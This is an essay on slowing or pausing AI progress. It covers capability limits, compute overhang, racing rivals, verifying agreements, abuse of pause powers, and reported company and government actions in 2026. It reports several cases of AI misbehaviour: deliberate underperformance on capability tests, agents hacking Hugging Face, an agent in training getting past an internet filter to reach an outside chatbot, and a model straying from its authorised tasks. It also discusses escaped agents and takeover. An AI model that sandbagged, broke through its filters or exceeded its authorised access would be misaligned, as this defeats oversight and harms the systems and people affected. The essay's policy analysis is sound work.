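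Limiting the pace of AI progress requires a measure of capability that stays reliable when a lot depends on it. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a limit of one point a month would keep progress near the pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Developers now try to make their models score highly, but under a limit, a company close to it would want its model to look weaker than it was. An AI system might also underperform deliberately if doing so would lead to its being more widely used. And a model could stay within the limit on average while becoming far better in one important area, such as AI research or hacking.

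Limits on software also don't stop companies from buying chips. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, hardware growth alone multiplies available compute by 3.75 each year. After a two-year pause in training, a company could have 14 times as much compute as before, and could then make a much larger jump than if it had never stopped. Bostrom lists this "overhang" among the ways a pause could increase the danger. Limiting the pace avoids most of the problem, because companies use the new hardware gradually. A pause could avoid it too, but only if it also covered chip purchases.

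### Rivals who don't stop

The most common objection to slowing down is that someone less careful will take the lead. In the first example in this section, launching now is worth 0.80 and waiting a year is worth 0.82. Suppose a rival might launch during that year, with an AI that carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the chance that the rival launches is above about 18 per cent, the careful company does better by launching now.

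The argument is valid, but every company can use it. If each thinks of itself as the careful one, all of them hurry, and the result is worse for everyone than if they had all waited. This is the case for rules that apply to the whole industry, and eventually to more than one country.

Countries that sign an international agreement need a way to check that the others are keeping to it. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and so many chips, but it is much harder to find out what the chips are doing. Inspectors would have to distinguish a training run or a team of automated researchers from an ordinary customer service, without learning the inspected country's trade secrets or military plans. Chan and colleagues want governments to pay for research into ways of doing this before they need them. They also want governments and data-centre operators to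 work out how to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down the whole site.

Better software gradually weakens any agreement of this kind. If dangerous AI research could one day run on a few thousand ordinary computers, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough. Verification is therefore most useful if it starts early, and it would probably gain us years rather than decades. In the models above, even a few years could be valuable if safety researchers used them well.

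States might also enforce a limit by threatening to sabotage whoever breaks it, though such threats risk escalation. Inspections take longer to arrange, but they let a government prove it is keeping the agreement.

### What a pause could make worse

Any mechanism that can stop AI research gives power to whoever controls it. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed one could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours. Preventing an AI takeover would do little good if it let one president shut down everybody else's AI. A law could reduce this danger if it set out the conditions for a pause in advance, applied them to government projects too, let courts review each decision, and made every order expire unless the legislature renewed it. These protections take time, so a government that meant to abuse its powers would probably avoid them by calling its first pause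 an emergency measure.

Exempting national security work from a pause would be especially risky. Bostrom expects it could push research from companies into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it and destructive uses get more attention. The pause might then leave fewer organisations with advanced AI without making any of them safer.

A pause can also come too early. If nothing happens, people may refuse to support another when they need it. A temporary pause might also become permanent because no politician wants to be responsible for ending it. The people superintelligence could have saved would then die, which Bostrom's critics sometimes overlook.

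These dangers are real, but they don't all apply to every policy. Reporting and embedded evaluators put very little burden on AI's users and keep most options open. A worldwide ban with no end date is the most burdensome policy and needs the most enforcement. It makes sense to begin with the lighter measures, particularly because they produce the evidence a government would need before trying anything stronger. But in a fast transition, that evidence might arrive only weeks before the decision, so laws and inspection teams have to be ready beforehand, even if nobody ever uses them.

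### What companies and governments did in 2026

Several AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had stopped external tests of its models' cyber skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

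OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company paused all other training of its most capable models and stopped testing them or letting them use tools. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

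Such short pauses sacrifice little. If a year's delay loses 1 per cent of the value of a good outcome, two weeks lose about 0.04 per cent, and the pause is worthwhile if it lowers a 20 per cent risk by even 0.03 percentage points. These pauses also show that a leading company can stop without collapsing. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, and no outsider has to agree before it resumes training, which the Associated Press reports it will do when it is confident in its additional safeguards.

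Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more lasting measures in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for embedded outside evaluators, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. The other two steps are harder because they depend on rivals. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Competition had already affected Anthropic's own policy in February, when, as Semafor reported, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

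On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These resemble some measures that Chan and colleagues recommend. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor who found a serious problem could not use it to make a company stop. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

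The United States and China have also begun to talk. After a summit in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's data centres. The next exchange is due by November.
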